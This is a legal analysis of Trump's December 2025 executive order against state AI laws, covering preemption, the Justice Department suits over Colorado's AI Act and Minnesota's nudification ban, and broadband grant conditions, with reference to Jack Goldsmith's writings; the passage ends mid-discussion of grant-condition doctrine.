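# Jack Goldsmith on the legality of Trump's 2025 executive order on state AI laws

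## What the order says and whether it can override state law

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on December 11, 2025. In it, he told federal agencies to challenge state artificial intelligence (AI) laws in court, look for federal money they could withhold from states with such laws, and prepare federal standards and a bill to replace those laws. An executive order is a written directive from the president to federal officials, not a statute. Much of the argument over this one concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause.

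Jack Goldsmith is a Harvard Law School professor who writes about presidential power. Under President George W. Bush, he headed the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on what the law permits. He runs the newsletter Executive Functions with Bob Bauer, who was White House Counsel to President Barack Obama. In *About Executive Functions*, they say they both believe in a vigorous presidency within an equally strong system of accountability. No published opinion by Goldsmith on the order's legality has been found, and a roundup in the newsletter briefly summarized the news of the signing without taking a position.

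Goldsmith has discussed AI in other settings. Two days before the signing, he talked with Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, about how automated decision systems might tighten a president's control over federal agencies. On May 1, 2026, he told the writer Sebastian Mallaby, in a conversation reproduced by the podcast directory CastFox, that legality aside, it was inevitable that the US government would gain control of the most powerful AI in some form. That conversation was about federal control of AI laboratories, not state legislatures.

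### How the order came about

Republican lawmakers had already tried twice in 2025 to pass a law blocking state AI regulation. They first put a moratorium on state AI laws in that year's large budget bill, and the version of the moratorium that the House of Representatives passed was to last ten years. According to the law professor Olivier Sylvain's *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court* (Tech Policy Press), the sponsors contorted the clause to fit the rules of budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a fiscal bill by simple majority. State policymakers, consumer groups and senators of both parties fought the moratorium, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State AI Regulation* (2026).

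A six-page draft of the executive order leaked on November 19, 2025. Bullock (2025) counted six substantive provisions among the draft's nine sections in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*. The draft drew opposition across the political spectrum, according to LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*. Republicans then tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill and failed again in early December. Trump signed the order within days.

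### What the order directs

The text in the Federal Register (2025), the federal government's official journal, also has nine sections. In Section 1, Trump objects that fifty state regimes make compliance hard, above all for start-ups, and that some state laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models. His example is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". He adds that some states regulate beyond their borders. He first proposes legislation, saying the administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard. Officials are to check the most onerous state laws by other means only until that standard exists.

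Section 2 of the order, a single sentence, declares a policy of sustaining American AI dominance "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". This policy is the standard for state laws in the later sections, but it includes no test for when a burden is more than minimal. In practice, the officials who apply it choose which laws to target.

Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days, until January 10, 2026, to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole responsibility is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. The section lists possible grounds for a challenge: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful "in the Attorney General's judgment". These grounds all predate the order, which gave the Task Force no new legal basis for challenging state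 laws.

Section 4 required the Secretary of Commerce to publish an evaluation of state AI laws within 90 days, by March 11, 2026. The evaluation had to identify "onerous" laws and laws that the Task Force should consider challenging. At a minimum, it had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The Secretary could also name state laws that promote innovation.

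Section 5 directed the Commerce Department to issue, by the same March date, conditions for the remaining money in the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program (BEAD), a grant program that Congress created in 2021. States with laws on the onerous list would lose their non-deployment funds, the BEAD money left after a state has funded its construction projects, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Other agencies were to review their discretionary grants and determine whether they could require a state not to enact a conflicting AI law or, if it already had one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

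The order's instructions to two regulators come closer to preemption. Section 6 gives the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) 90 days from the publication of the Commerce list to open a proceeding on whether AI models should have a single federal standard for reporting and disclosure, which would override any state laws in conflict with it. Section 7 gave the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until March 11 to issue a policy statement, which explains how an agency reads the law but, unlike a rule, does not bind the public. The FCC is to determine "whether" to act, but the FTC must explain "the circumstances under which" the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs, so Trump had already decided that such circumstances exist.

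Section 8 turns to Congress. Trump's special advisor for AI and cryptocurrency and his chief science and technology aide were to draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. The section sets no deadline. The draft may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on:

- child safety;
- AI computing and data center infrastructure, apart from generally applicable permitting reforms;
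- a state government's own purchase and use of AI;
- "other topics as shall be determined".

These exceptions apply only to the recommendation. Sections 3 and 4 contain no similar wording, so the text would allow the Task Force to sue over a child safety law and the Commerce Department to list one. In *President Trump's AI National Policy Executive Order Is an Unambiguous Threat*, the liberal think tank Center for American Progress accuses the administration of breaking its promise to exempt child safety and data center laws, and the order's wording supports that objection.

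Section 9 contains clauses that presidents routinely add. Officials must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", and nobody gains a right to enforce it against the government. Courts have differed on how far the first clause can protect an order from legal challenge. In *Building & Construction Trades Department v. Allbaugh* (2002), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order on construction contracts by President George W. Bush, partly because officials were to follow it only as far as the law allowed. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the Ninth Circuit refused to uphold an order that threatened "sanctuary" cities with the loss of federal grants on the strength of similar words, because that reading would have left the order's plain command without effect. Most of Order 14365 is closer to the order in *Allbaugh*, because officials can study,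 publish, propose and sue without breaking any law, but the funding section is more open to legal challenge.

### Why preemption needs a federal law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI, ranks the Constitution, the federal laws made under it, and treaties above state law, but it does not list executive orders. Courts divide preemption by federal statute into three kinds. One is express preemption, in which Congress states in the statute that it overrides state law. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services.

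Field preemption does not require an express preemption clause. It applies when federal regulation of a subject is so extensive, or the federal interest in it so strong, that a court infers Congress left the states no room to regulate it. The Supreme Court reached that conclusion about the registration of foreign nationals in *Hines v. Davidowitz* (1941).

Conflict preemption applies when nobody can obey both the state and the federal law, or when the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), an injured driver argued that her car should have had an airbag. The Court rejected her claim because a federal safety regulation had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a ruling for her would have removed that choice. As in *Geier*, an agency's regulation can also preempt state law, as long as Congress gave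 the agency the power to issue it.

In each case a court starts from something that Congress enacted or authorized. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the Supreme Court's majority in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) that the Supremacy Clause gives priority to the laws of the United States, not to the criminal enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers. Justice Neil Gorsuch's lead opinion in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) required anyone who asserts preemption to point to constitutional text or a federal statute. The policy in section 2 of the order is neither, so until Congress enacts it, a state law can conflict with it completely and remain in force.

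Courts can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution, even if it conflicts with no federal statute. The Task Force can therefore challenge state laws under the First Amendment or the dormant Commerce Clause, the court-made rule that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce. The order does not affect the strength of these claims.

### Whether the order claims to preempt

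Trump did not declare any state law void, and no sentence of the order releases a company from a duty under state law. The request for preemptive legislation in section 8 would be pointless if the order had already preempted state law. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, observes that the president generally cannot preempt state law "by presidential fiat" and that this order does not purport to. An analysis in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, concludes that the order "did not formally preempt state law" and used familiar administrative tools to sidestep the question of preemption. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also said that the order does not apply directly against the states, Axios reported in December 2025.

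Critics agree that the president lacks the power to override state laws, but they describe the order differently. The Center for American Progress accuses Trump of unlawfully trying to nullify state laws, which treats the order as an attempt at preemption. The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) fits the text better. It argues that neither the Constitution nor Congress has given the president power to preempt state AI rules by order, and that the order aims to intimidate states into dropping their laws. The conservatives Thomas Jipping and John Malcolm also expressed doubts in The Daily Signal's *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*.

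Supporters mostly defend the policy and concede the legal limit. The libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a positive step" because a patchwork of state rules could disrupt AI at a critical stage, and because many AI questions cross state lines and belong at the federal level. It also acknowledged that an order lacks the lasting power of legislation. The two camps therefore disagree less about preemption itself than the rhetoric suggests. They are divided over whether a president should use lawsuits and grant conditions to obtain from the states what Congress has declined to impose on them. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog faults that strategy because Trump neither urged Congress to pass a comprehensive framework nor identified existing statutes that clearly preempt state law, and relied on the premise that state AI laws are constitutionally suspect. The criticism about Congress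 is too strong, given section 8. The criticism about statutes holds for most of the order. The FTC provision does name a statute, but it requires a broad reading of a law on deceptive trade practices.

### Whether a president could preempt alone

If Trump or a later president went further and declared state AI laws void, the relevant precedent would be *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the leading case on presidential action without Congress. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize the country's steel mills to avert a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman, and Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power must come from either an act of Congress or the Constitution.

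Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized the act and uncertain when Congress has been silent, a situation he called a "zone of twilight". It is weakest when the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Such an act is lawful only if the Constitution gives the president a power that Congress cannot take away.

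The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium in July 2025 is some evidence that a decree against state AI laws would fall in the weakest category of presidential power. Several justices in *Youngstown* gave weight to Congress's decision to leave a power to seize plants out of the Taft-Hartley labor act of 1947 after considering it. The parallel is imperfect because Taft-Hartley was an enacted statute with its own procedure for dangerous strikes, while the Senate's vote produced no law. Senators may also have disliked the moratorium's form more than its goal. But placing the decree in the zone of twilight would hardly save it, because the president would still need some constitutional power to rely on, and Article I gives the regulation of interstate commerce to Congress. AI for Lawyers' *Trump's December 11, 2025 AI Order* applies *Youngstown* even to the milder order that Trump signed,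 and faults him for pursuing national uniformity through pressure and litigation instead of durable legislation.

An executive order can preempt state law when a statute authorizes it. In *Old Dominion Branch No. 496 v. Austin* (1974), the Supreme Court held that an order on labor relations in the federal workforce preempted state law because Congress had given the president authority over that workforce. Order 14365 opens with the usual citation of "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". The statutes it then cites concern the Commerce Department's communications functions, the BEAD program and the FTC's power over deceptive practices. None of them gives the president authority over state AI laws.

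In "The President's Completion Power" (2006), Goldsmith and his Harvard colleague John Manning described a presidential power to supply the incidental details needed to carry out a scheme that Congress has enacted, even where the statute does not expressly delegate that task. By that definition, the president needs a statutory scheme to complete.

The best precedent for a president who wants to preempt state law without Congress comes from foreign affairs. *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California law that required insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs. President Bill Clinton had made an executive agreement with Germany, which is an international agreement made without the Senate's consent to a treaty, that steered such claims to a German foundation. The agreement had no preemption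 clause, but the Court set aside the California law by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's chosen way of settling the dispute. Goldsmith had criticized a related doctrine, foreign-affairs preemption that judges create themselves, in "Federal Courts, Foreign Affairs, and Federalism" (1997).

The Court later limited *Garamendi* in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had found that the United States broke a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush sent the Attorney General a memorandum declaring that state courts would give effect to the judgment. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the president had compelling interests, but held that they did not allow him to turn a treaty without direct domestic force into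 law that binds the states. Roberts wrote that *Garamendi* and the cases before it rested on presidents' long practice of settling private claims against foreign governments and nationals, a practice in which Congress had acquiesced.

Anyone arguing that a president can preempt state AI laws would have to start with the passage in section 1 about a "race with adversaries". That passage offers weak support, because no agreement with a foreign government is involved and state rules on hiring software or chatbots regulate domestic business. *Medellín* is the closer match. In that case, President Bush also tried to bind states through a memorandum to federal officials, and he could at least cite a treaty obligation. Under current law, a president acting alone could not displace state AI laws, which probably explains why Trump's lawyers wrote an order that does not try to.

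### Congress since the order

The administration produced a legislative framework in March 2026, which returned the decision to Congress. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by October 26, 2026, when the website Addicting Info published *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported on November 29 that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025. Without a new statute, the Task Force must base its cases on older federal laws and the Constitution.

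## Justice Department lawsuits against state AI laws

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, a day before the order's deadline. In the memo announcing it, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Justice Department, 2026), she repeated Trump's complaint about a patchwork of state rules. The department has since entered two known disputes over state AI laws, in Colorado and Minnesota. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had started both. In November 2026 the department formed another task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

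### From a list to an injunction

Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes how a challenge under the order is meant to proceed. The Commerce Department refers a state law to the Task Force, which chooses a legal theory and sues. The Task Force must then win an injunction, a court order that stops state officials from enforcing the law.

A challenger can ask for a preliminary injunction to block the state law while the case proceeds. The challenger must show that it will probably win, that without the injunction it would suffer harm that no later remedy could repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor it. Until a judge grants the injunction, the law stays in force and a company that ignores it risks a penalty.

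The Commerce Department missed its March 11 deadline. It still hadn't released a list when the Justice Department joined the Colorado case on April 24, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Section 3 does not require a referral before the Justice Department can sue.

### Whether the president can order the suits

Trump's power to order such suits is fairly clear. The Constitution gives the president the executive power and the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and federal statutes put the government's litigation under the Attorney General. Presidents of both parties have sued states. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), for example, the Obama administration persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down most of the challenged parts of an Arizona immigration law.

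Even if the instruction to sue is lawful, the government may not have a right to bring every claim. A company can bring a dormant Commerce Clause claim under section 1983, a civil rights statute, as the Supreme Court held in *Dennis v. Higgins* (1991). But that statute protects a "citizen" or "other person", terms that don't fit the United States well, so the government would probably have to rely on the courts' traditional power to grant injunctions.

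The best precedent for a Justice Department lawsuit against a state AI law is *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court let the federal government get an injunction against the leaders of a strike that had stopped interstate trains and the mail. The department relied on *Debs* when it sued Texas over an abortion law in 2021, but the Court dismissed its review of the case without deciding whether the government could sue. In 2025 the department brought Commerce Clause claims against New York and Vermont over laws that charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage. A similar claim against a state AI law would have some precedent, but the state could still contest the government's right to bring it.

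Federal lawyers can avoid much of this difficulty by taking part in a company's lawsuit. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General intervene in certain suits over the denial of equal protection on grounds such as race or sex. Another statute lets department lawyers attend to the federal government's interests in any pending suit, often by filing a statement of interest. The department intervened in a case in Colorado and filed a statement of interest in one in Minnesota.

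### The dormant Commerce Clause tests

Paul Hastings' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Challenging State AI Laws* predicted that the dormant Commerce Clause would be the Task Force's main theory. The Center for American Progress traces the theory to an argument that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made in September 2025.

Courts are strictest with laws that discriminate against other states. Such a law survives only if it serves a legitimate local purpose that no neutral rule could serve as well. To use an example from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, courts would probably strike down a statute that burdens out-of-state AI developers and exempts local ones to give them an advantage.

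A law that treats locals and outsiders alike faces the milder test of *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Courts uphold such a law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, although the grower already had a packing plant 31 miles away in California. The grower would have had to build a second plant for about $200,000, mainly so that buyers would know the fruit came from Arizona. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower.

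Challengers have also objected to state laws with effects beyond the state's borders. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Court struck down a Connecticut law that required brewers to affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighboring states. The justices asked whether the law's "practical effect" was to control conduct elsewhere. If courts applied that test broadly, most state AI laws would be at risk, because developers sell the same models nationwide.

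The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the broad reading in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in tight pens, and nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states. The producers conceded that the ban did not discriminate, but relied on the broad reading to argue that its effect on farms elsewhere made it almost automatically invalid. They also lost their claim under *Pike*, five to four, and the justices disagreed about the reasons. Six justices still accepted that courts may balance burdens against benefits, and four of those six would have let the producers try to prove their case.

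A state still may not directly regulate a sale that has no connection to the state. American Experiment's *Federal judge halts Minnesota AG Ellison from enforcing new prescription drug price* recounts that, after *Ross*, federal judge Patrick Schiltz blocked a Minnesota law on generic drug prices because it reached transactions outside the state. *Ross* also did not overrule older decisions that struck down neutral state rules for obstructing interstate trucks and trains. The Task Force could compare AI services to that traffic, although a duty to publish a report obstructs an AI service much less than a limit on train length obstructs rail traffic.

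Supporters of the suits argue that AI companies operate across the country and the world, so fifty sets of rules would burden the whole market. The Cato Institute compares state AI laws to state data privacy laws, which one of its analysts criticized on similar grounds in 2019. The cost to a small company may be real, but to win under *Pike*, the Task Force would need evidence that a particular law burdens interstate commerce far more than it helps the state's residents.

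Bullock expects the laws named in the order, and the best-known state laws on the safety of advanced AI, to survive Commerce Clause challenges, though he allows that some other state law might be struck down. Olivier Sylvain was more sweeping. The title of his essay, which he discussed with Hendrix in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), calls the order dead on arrival in court. Bullock's forecast is more convincing because the outcome depends heavily on each law's wording and effects.

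### Goldsmith and Sykes on state internet laws

Companies made the patchwork argument against internet laws long before they made it against AI laws. Goldsmith and Alan Sykes, then both law professors at the University of Chicago, answered it in detail in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, a 2001 essay in the Yale Law Journal. The essay deals mainly with online pornography and junk email.

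Goldsmith and Sykes criticized *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), in which a federal court blocked a New York law against sending minors sexual material online. The judge assumed that a website could not keep New Yorkers out, so a bookseller in another state might remove a lawful book for fear of prosecution in New York. She found that such burdens outweighed the law's benefits. She also found that publishers would face inconsistent rules from different states, so the internet had to be a "national preserve". Goldsmith and Sykes argued that this reasoning would invalidate nearly every state rule on internet communication, including libel and consumer protection laws.

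They first disputed the facts. One age-verification company had already issued about three million adult identification numbers, which some 46,000 websites accepted. Software could correctly identify a visitor's country 90 to 98 percent of the time, and the visitor's state 80 to 95 percent of the time. They argued that these tools could be useful despite being imperfect, just as drinking laws are useful even though some teenagers have fake identification.

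Their economic argument treats a harm that crosses a state border like pollution. If each unit of a product does *t* dollars of harm to people who neither make nor buy it, the market price leaves out that harm and companies produce too much. A tax of *t* per unit corrects the price. Production falls and buyers in other states pay more, but society as a whole gains because companies stop making units that are worth less to buyers than their full cost. A tax below *t* also helps, while one far above *t* can do more harm than good. A fine or regulation can have the same effect. Costs outside the state are therefore a normal result of good regulation, and a court should ask whether they are out of proportion to the local harm.

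Goldsmith and Sykes applied the same test to inconsistent state rules. In the cases they reviewed, differences between states' rules made compliance more expensive, as differences in tort and securities law routinely do, but no state required what another prohibited. They argued that such costs matter only if they clearly exceed the benefits of letting states choose their own rules. They did see a problem with pointless variation. If one state required the label "ADV" on advertising emails and another required "ADVERT", a sender could cheaply use both, but nobody would benefit from the difference. A court might ask the second state to explain why it did not accept the first state's label.

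They also doubted that judges were good at this kind of weighing. Only two of the Supreme Court's roughly forty dormant Commerce Clause decisions in the previous twenty years had depended on it. They wrote that Congress had learned from state experiments with internet regulation, and that aggressive rulings against the states would end those experiments early. But they accepted that courts might sometimes strike down a state law for clearly excessive costs.

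Later courts moved toward Goldsmith and Sykes's position. Three months after their essay appeared, the Washington Supreme Court quoted them in reversing a ruling they had criticized, which had gone against the state's junk email law. The majority in *Ross* also cited the essay, according to Stanford Law School, where Sykes now teaches. Justice Gorsuch borrowed its list of ordinary state laws with effects elsewhere, such as libel and franchise laws. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography websites verify their visitors' ages. That was a First Amendment decision, but it undercuts the assumption in *Pataki* that such checks are not feasible. The Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* finds the order at odds with how the doctrine has developed.

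In a later Texas Law Review article, Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argued that the validity of state internet rules should generally depend on "the feasibility of geolocation", a phrase quoted in *The Internet and the Dormant Commerce Clause: A Reply to Goldsmith and Volokh*. If a website can cheaply tell which state a user is in, it can apply that state's law or refuse access.

The geolocation test would distinguish between AI laws that *Pataki* would have treated the same way. A chatbot operator can limit a warning to users in one state, but a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, so a rule on training affects users everywhere. The Task Force would have its strongest Commerce Clause case if two states imposed incompatible requirements on the same model. This analysis applies Goldsmith's older work, and he has not taken this position on the order.

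### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, was the only state AI law that Trump singled out in the order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado enacted it in 2024 and later postponed its start to June 30, 2026. The state had repealed the act by mid-July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026), but the text that xAI and the Justice Department challenged is still a useful example.

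The act covered AI systems that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. The developers of these systems and the businesses that deployed them had to use reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from algorithmic discrimination. Many deployers also had to assess their systems' effects, tell people that AI was in use, and explain adverse decisions.

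The act would probably have passed the discrimination test. It applied to companies doing business in Colorado wherever they were based, and its exemption for some small deployers depended on size, not location.

An objection to the act's reach beyond Colorado would have been harder to dismiss. A developer in California would have had to prepare documents there and might have changed a product it sold nationwide. But the act's duties protected Colorado residents, unlike the Minnesota drug-price law, and under *Ross* effects in other states are not enough on their own to invalidate a law. The Tenth Circuit, which hears appeals from Colorado, followed *Pataki* in *ACLU v. Johnson* (1999). In 2015, however, it upheld Colorado's renewable energy quota despite the effects on power producers in other states, in an opinion by Gorsuch, then a judge on that court.

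Under *Pike*, a court would have weighed the cost of assessments and notices against the benefit of less discrimination. The challenger would have needed evidence of harm to the interstate market. The Supreme Court held in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978) that higher costs for particular companies are not enough. A Commerce Clause claim would therefore probably have failed, although the act never operated long enough to produce much evidence on either side.

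Federal lawyers chose a different legal theory when they challenged Colorado's AI law. xAI had sued over the law on April 9, 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The federal government joined the suit on April 24, apparently its first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. Jenner & Block found nothing in the federal complaint about the law's effects on other states.

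The Justice Department alleged instead that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause. It objected to the act's requirement that companies prevent unintentional disparate impact, meaning worse results for a group defined by a trait such as race or sex. The department argued that this duty would push companies to treat people differently by race or sex. It also objected to an exemption for some uses of AI that aim to increase diversity.

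The objection to the exemption is stronger than the objection to disparate impact, because the Supreme Court has become much less tolerant of racial preferences since it ended race-conscious college admissions in 2023. The objection to disparate impact would reach far beyond Colorado, because federal employment law has included liability for disparate impact for decades and the Court recognized it in housing law in 2015. Colorado's definition also covered only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, so the state could argue that it had extended existing discrimination law to a new tool. The repeal makes a ruling on these arguments less likely, because courts ordinarily dismiss requests to block a law that no longer exists.

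### First Amendment claims

The order's First Amendment objection concerns compelled disclosure. Freedom of speech includes a right not to speak, but that right is weaker for businesses when they sell goods and services. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply that lenient test to a California law that made pregnancy clinics post notices about state-funded abortions, because the clinics did not provide those services and abortion was a controversial subject.

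*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is a helpful precedent for opponents of AI disclosure laws. California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional because it made companies express views on contested subjects.

AI laws vary in how close they come to that line. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, which is mostly a matter of fact. It also requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk, which involves more judgment. Colorado's act had a similar weak point because it required developers to describe on their websites how they managed the risk of algorithmic discrimination. A court could strike down such a provision and leave the rest of the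 statute in force. The right to stay silent belongs to the companies, so a developer would be a more natural plaintiff than the United States.

The Minnesota case involves speech but not compelled disclosure. In May 2026 the state enacted a ban on "nudification" technology, which uses AI to create fake nude images of real people. xAI sued in late July, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment. Fortune (2026) reported that the company did not contest the state's interest in banning the distribution of such images without consent. In its emergency motion, xAI asked the court to bar enforcement only against itself (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison*, 2026). The court denied a temporary order, and the law took effect on August 1.

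The Justice Department invoked Trump's order in a statement of interest filed on August 18, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Federal lawyers argued that Minnesota's definition of an intimate part was broader than the federal one and would cover an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. They also warned that excessive state measures could harm national and economic security. They took no side on the injunction, as The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* noted.

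The comparison with federal law is a weak argument for preemption, because a state may usually go further than Congress has. The swimming pool example is more useful for xAI's First Amendment claim, since it suggests that the ban covers harmless images. The order's child safety exception did not keep the department out of the case. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* points out that the ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

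In early September Judge Donovan Frank denied a preliminary injunction. He left the First Amendment question open and ruled that xAI had not shown immediate, irreparable harm, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He also wrote that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). A federal appeals court has since sided with xAI and paused the law, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*. The pause is not a final ruling on whether the ban is constitutional.

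## Withholding broadband money and other grants

The Justice Department can stop a state AI law only if a judge agrees. Under Section 5 of the order, federal agencies instead hold back grants from states that keep such laws. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, considers Section 5 the provision with the most potential to affect state AI legislation.

### The broadband money at stake

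Congress put $42.45 billion into BEAD. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the program, divided most of the money among 56 states and territories in June 2023. States were to spend it mainly on building networks, but the statute also allows other uses, such as Wi-Fi in apartment buildings and programs that help people get online.

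In June 2025 NTIA restructured the program and withdrew its approval of all non-deployment spending. It also dropped a preference for fiber-optic cable and told states to favor the cheapest technology. The first round of construction proposals left about $21 billion, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026), or nearly half the program's funding.

Section 5(a) bars states with listed laws from non-deployment funds only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". States could lose billions of dollars if federal law permits this condition, but if it does not, NTIA can comply with the order without withholding anything. The qualifier also makes the order itself hard to challenge, because a state cannot easily show harm until NTIA says which states it will exclude.

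Wisconsin is an example of the choice a state could face. NTIA allocated the state about $1.06 billion. In April 2026, Governor Tony Evers (2026) asked NTIA to release the rest of the state's money, which he put at more than $300 million. That leaves at most about $750 million for construction and other approved costs.

The Commerce Department had not listed any Wisconsin law when Evers wrote. It could list a 2024 state law that requires political advertisements to disclose AI-generated content, with a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, because the order singles out laws that compel disclosure. Section 5(a) does not let a state keep a listed law by promising not to enforce it. Wisconsin would therefore have to repeal the law or forgo the $300 million, and few legislators would give up that much money to keep it.

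The threat would put the most pressure on states that broadly support Trump. Bullock quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued during the 2025 moratorium fight that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD money, while California and New York can afford to do without it.

### Whether NTIA has the power

The Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, so an agency may attach a condition to a grant only if Congress has authorized it. The BEAD statute, 47 U.S.C. 1702, does not mention AI.

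The administration's best argument starts from subsections (e) and (f) of the statute, which the order cites. These require NTIA to review each state's proposal and decide whether the planned use of the money is in the public interest and serves the statute's purposes. They also let NTIA approve further uses it finds necessary to the program's goals. Federal lawyers could say that this discretion covers a state's AI laws because, in the order's words, fragmented AI regulation "threatens to undermine BEAD-funded deployments" and the growth of applications that need fast networks. They could add that the leftover money exists only because of the administration's savings. Out of Control's *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws* defends the order as an attempt to slow state AI laws "without overreaching".

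States can reply that, under the statute, NTIA judges how a state will use the money, not what other laws the state has. A plan to buy laptops for a library serves the same purpose whether or not the state regulates chatbots. Congress also set a formula for dividing the money, based largely on how many homes and businesses lacked service, and a lower construction bill does not change that formula. States can also point out that NTIA justified its reforms in its *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) by accusing the Biden administration of imposing "significant non-statutory burdens", and that a condition about AI laws would be another such burden.

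The states have the better reading. Bullock is more cautious about the outcome and writes that "no one knows for sure" whether the administration can lawfully withhold the money. But he finds nothing in the statute that gives the administration unlimited discretion to withhold it for unrelated goals.

Federal lawyers might use Goldsmith and Manning's idea of a completion power to argue that the AI condition is an incidental detail of the BEAD program. That argument would be strained, because the condition concerns a subject the statute does not address and would decide whether a state gets the money at all.

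### Clarity, relatedness and coercion

The Supreme Court has also limited the conditions that even Congress can attach to grants. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981), residents of a Pennsylvania institution relied on a federal law that listed rights for people with developmental disabilities. The Court compared a federal grant to a contract, which a state must accept knowingly. It held that Congress had not clearly made those rights a condition of the money.

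The AI condition has the same weakness. States joined BEAD under a 2021 statute that gave them no warning about AI laws. NTIA could argue that it has not yet released the non-deployment funds, so a new notice would tell states the terms before they took the money. But a federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in *West Virginia v. Department of the Treasury* (2023), Republican-led states' challenge to a pandemic relief law's limit on tax cuts. The court held that an agency's rule could not supply clarity that Congress had left out.

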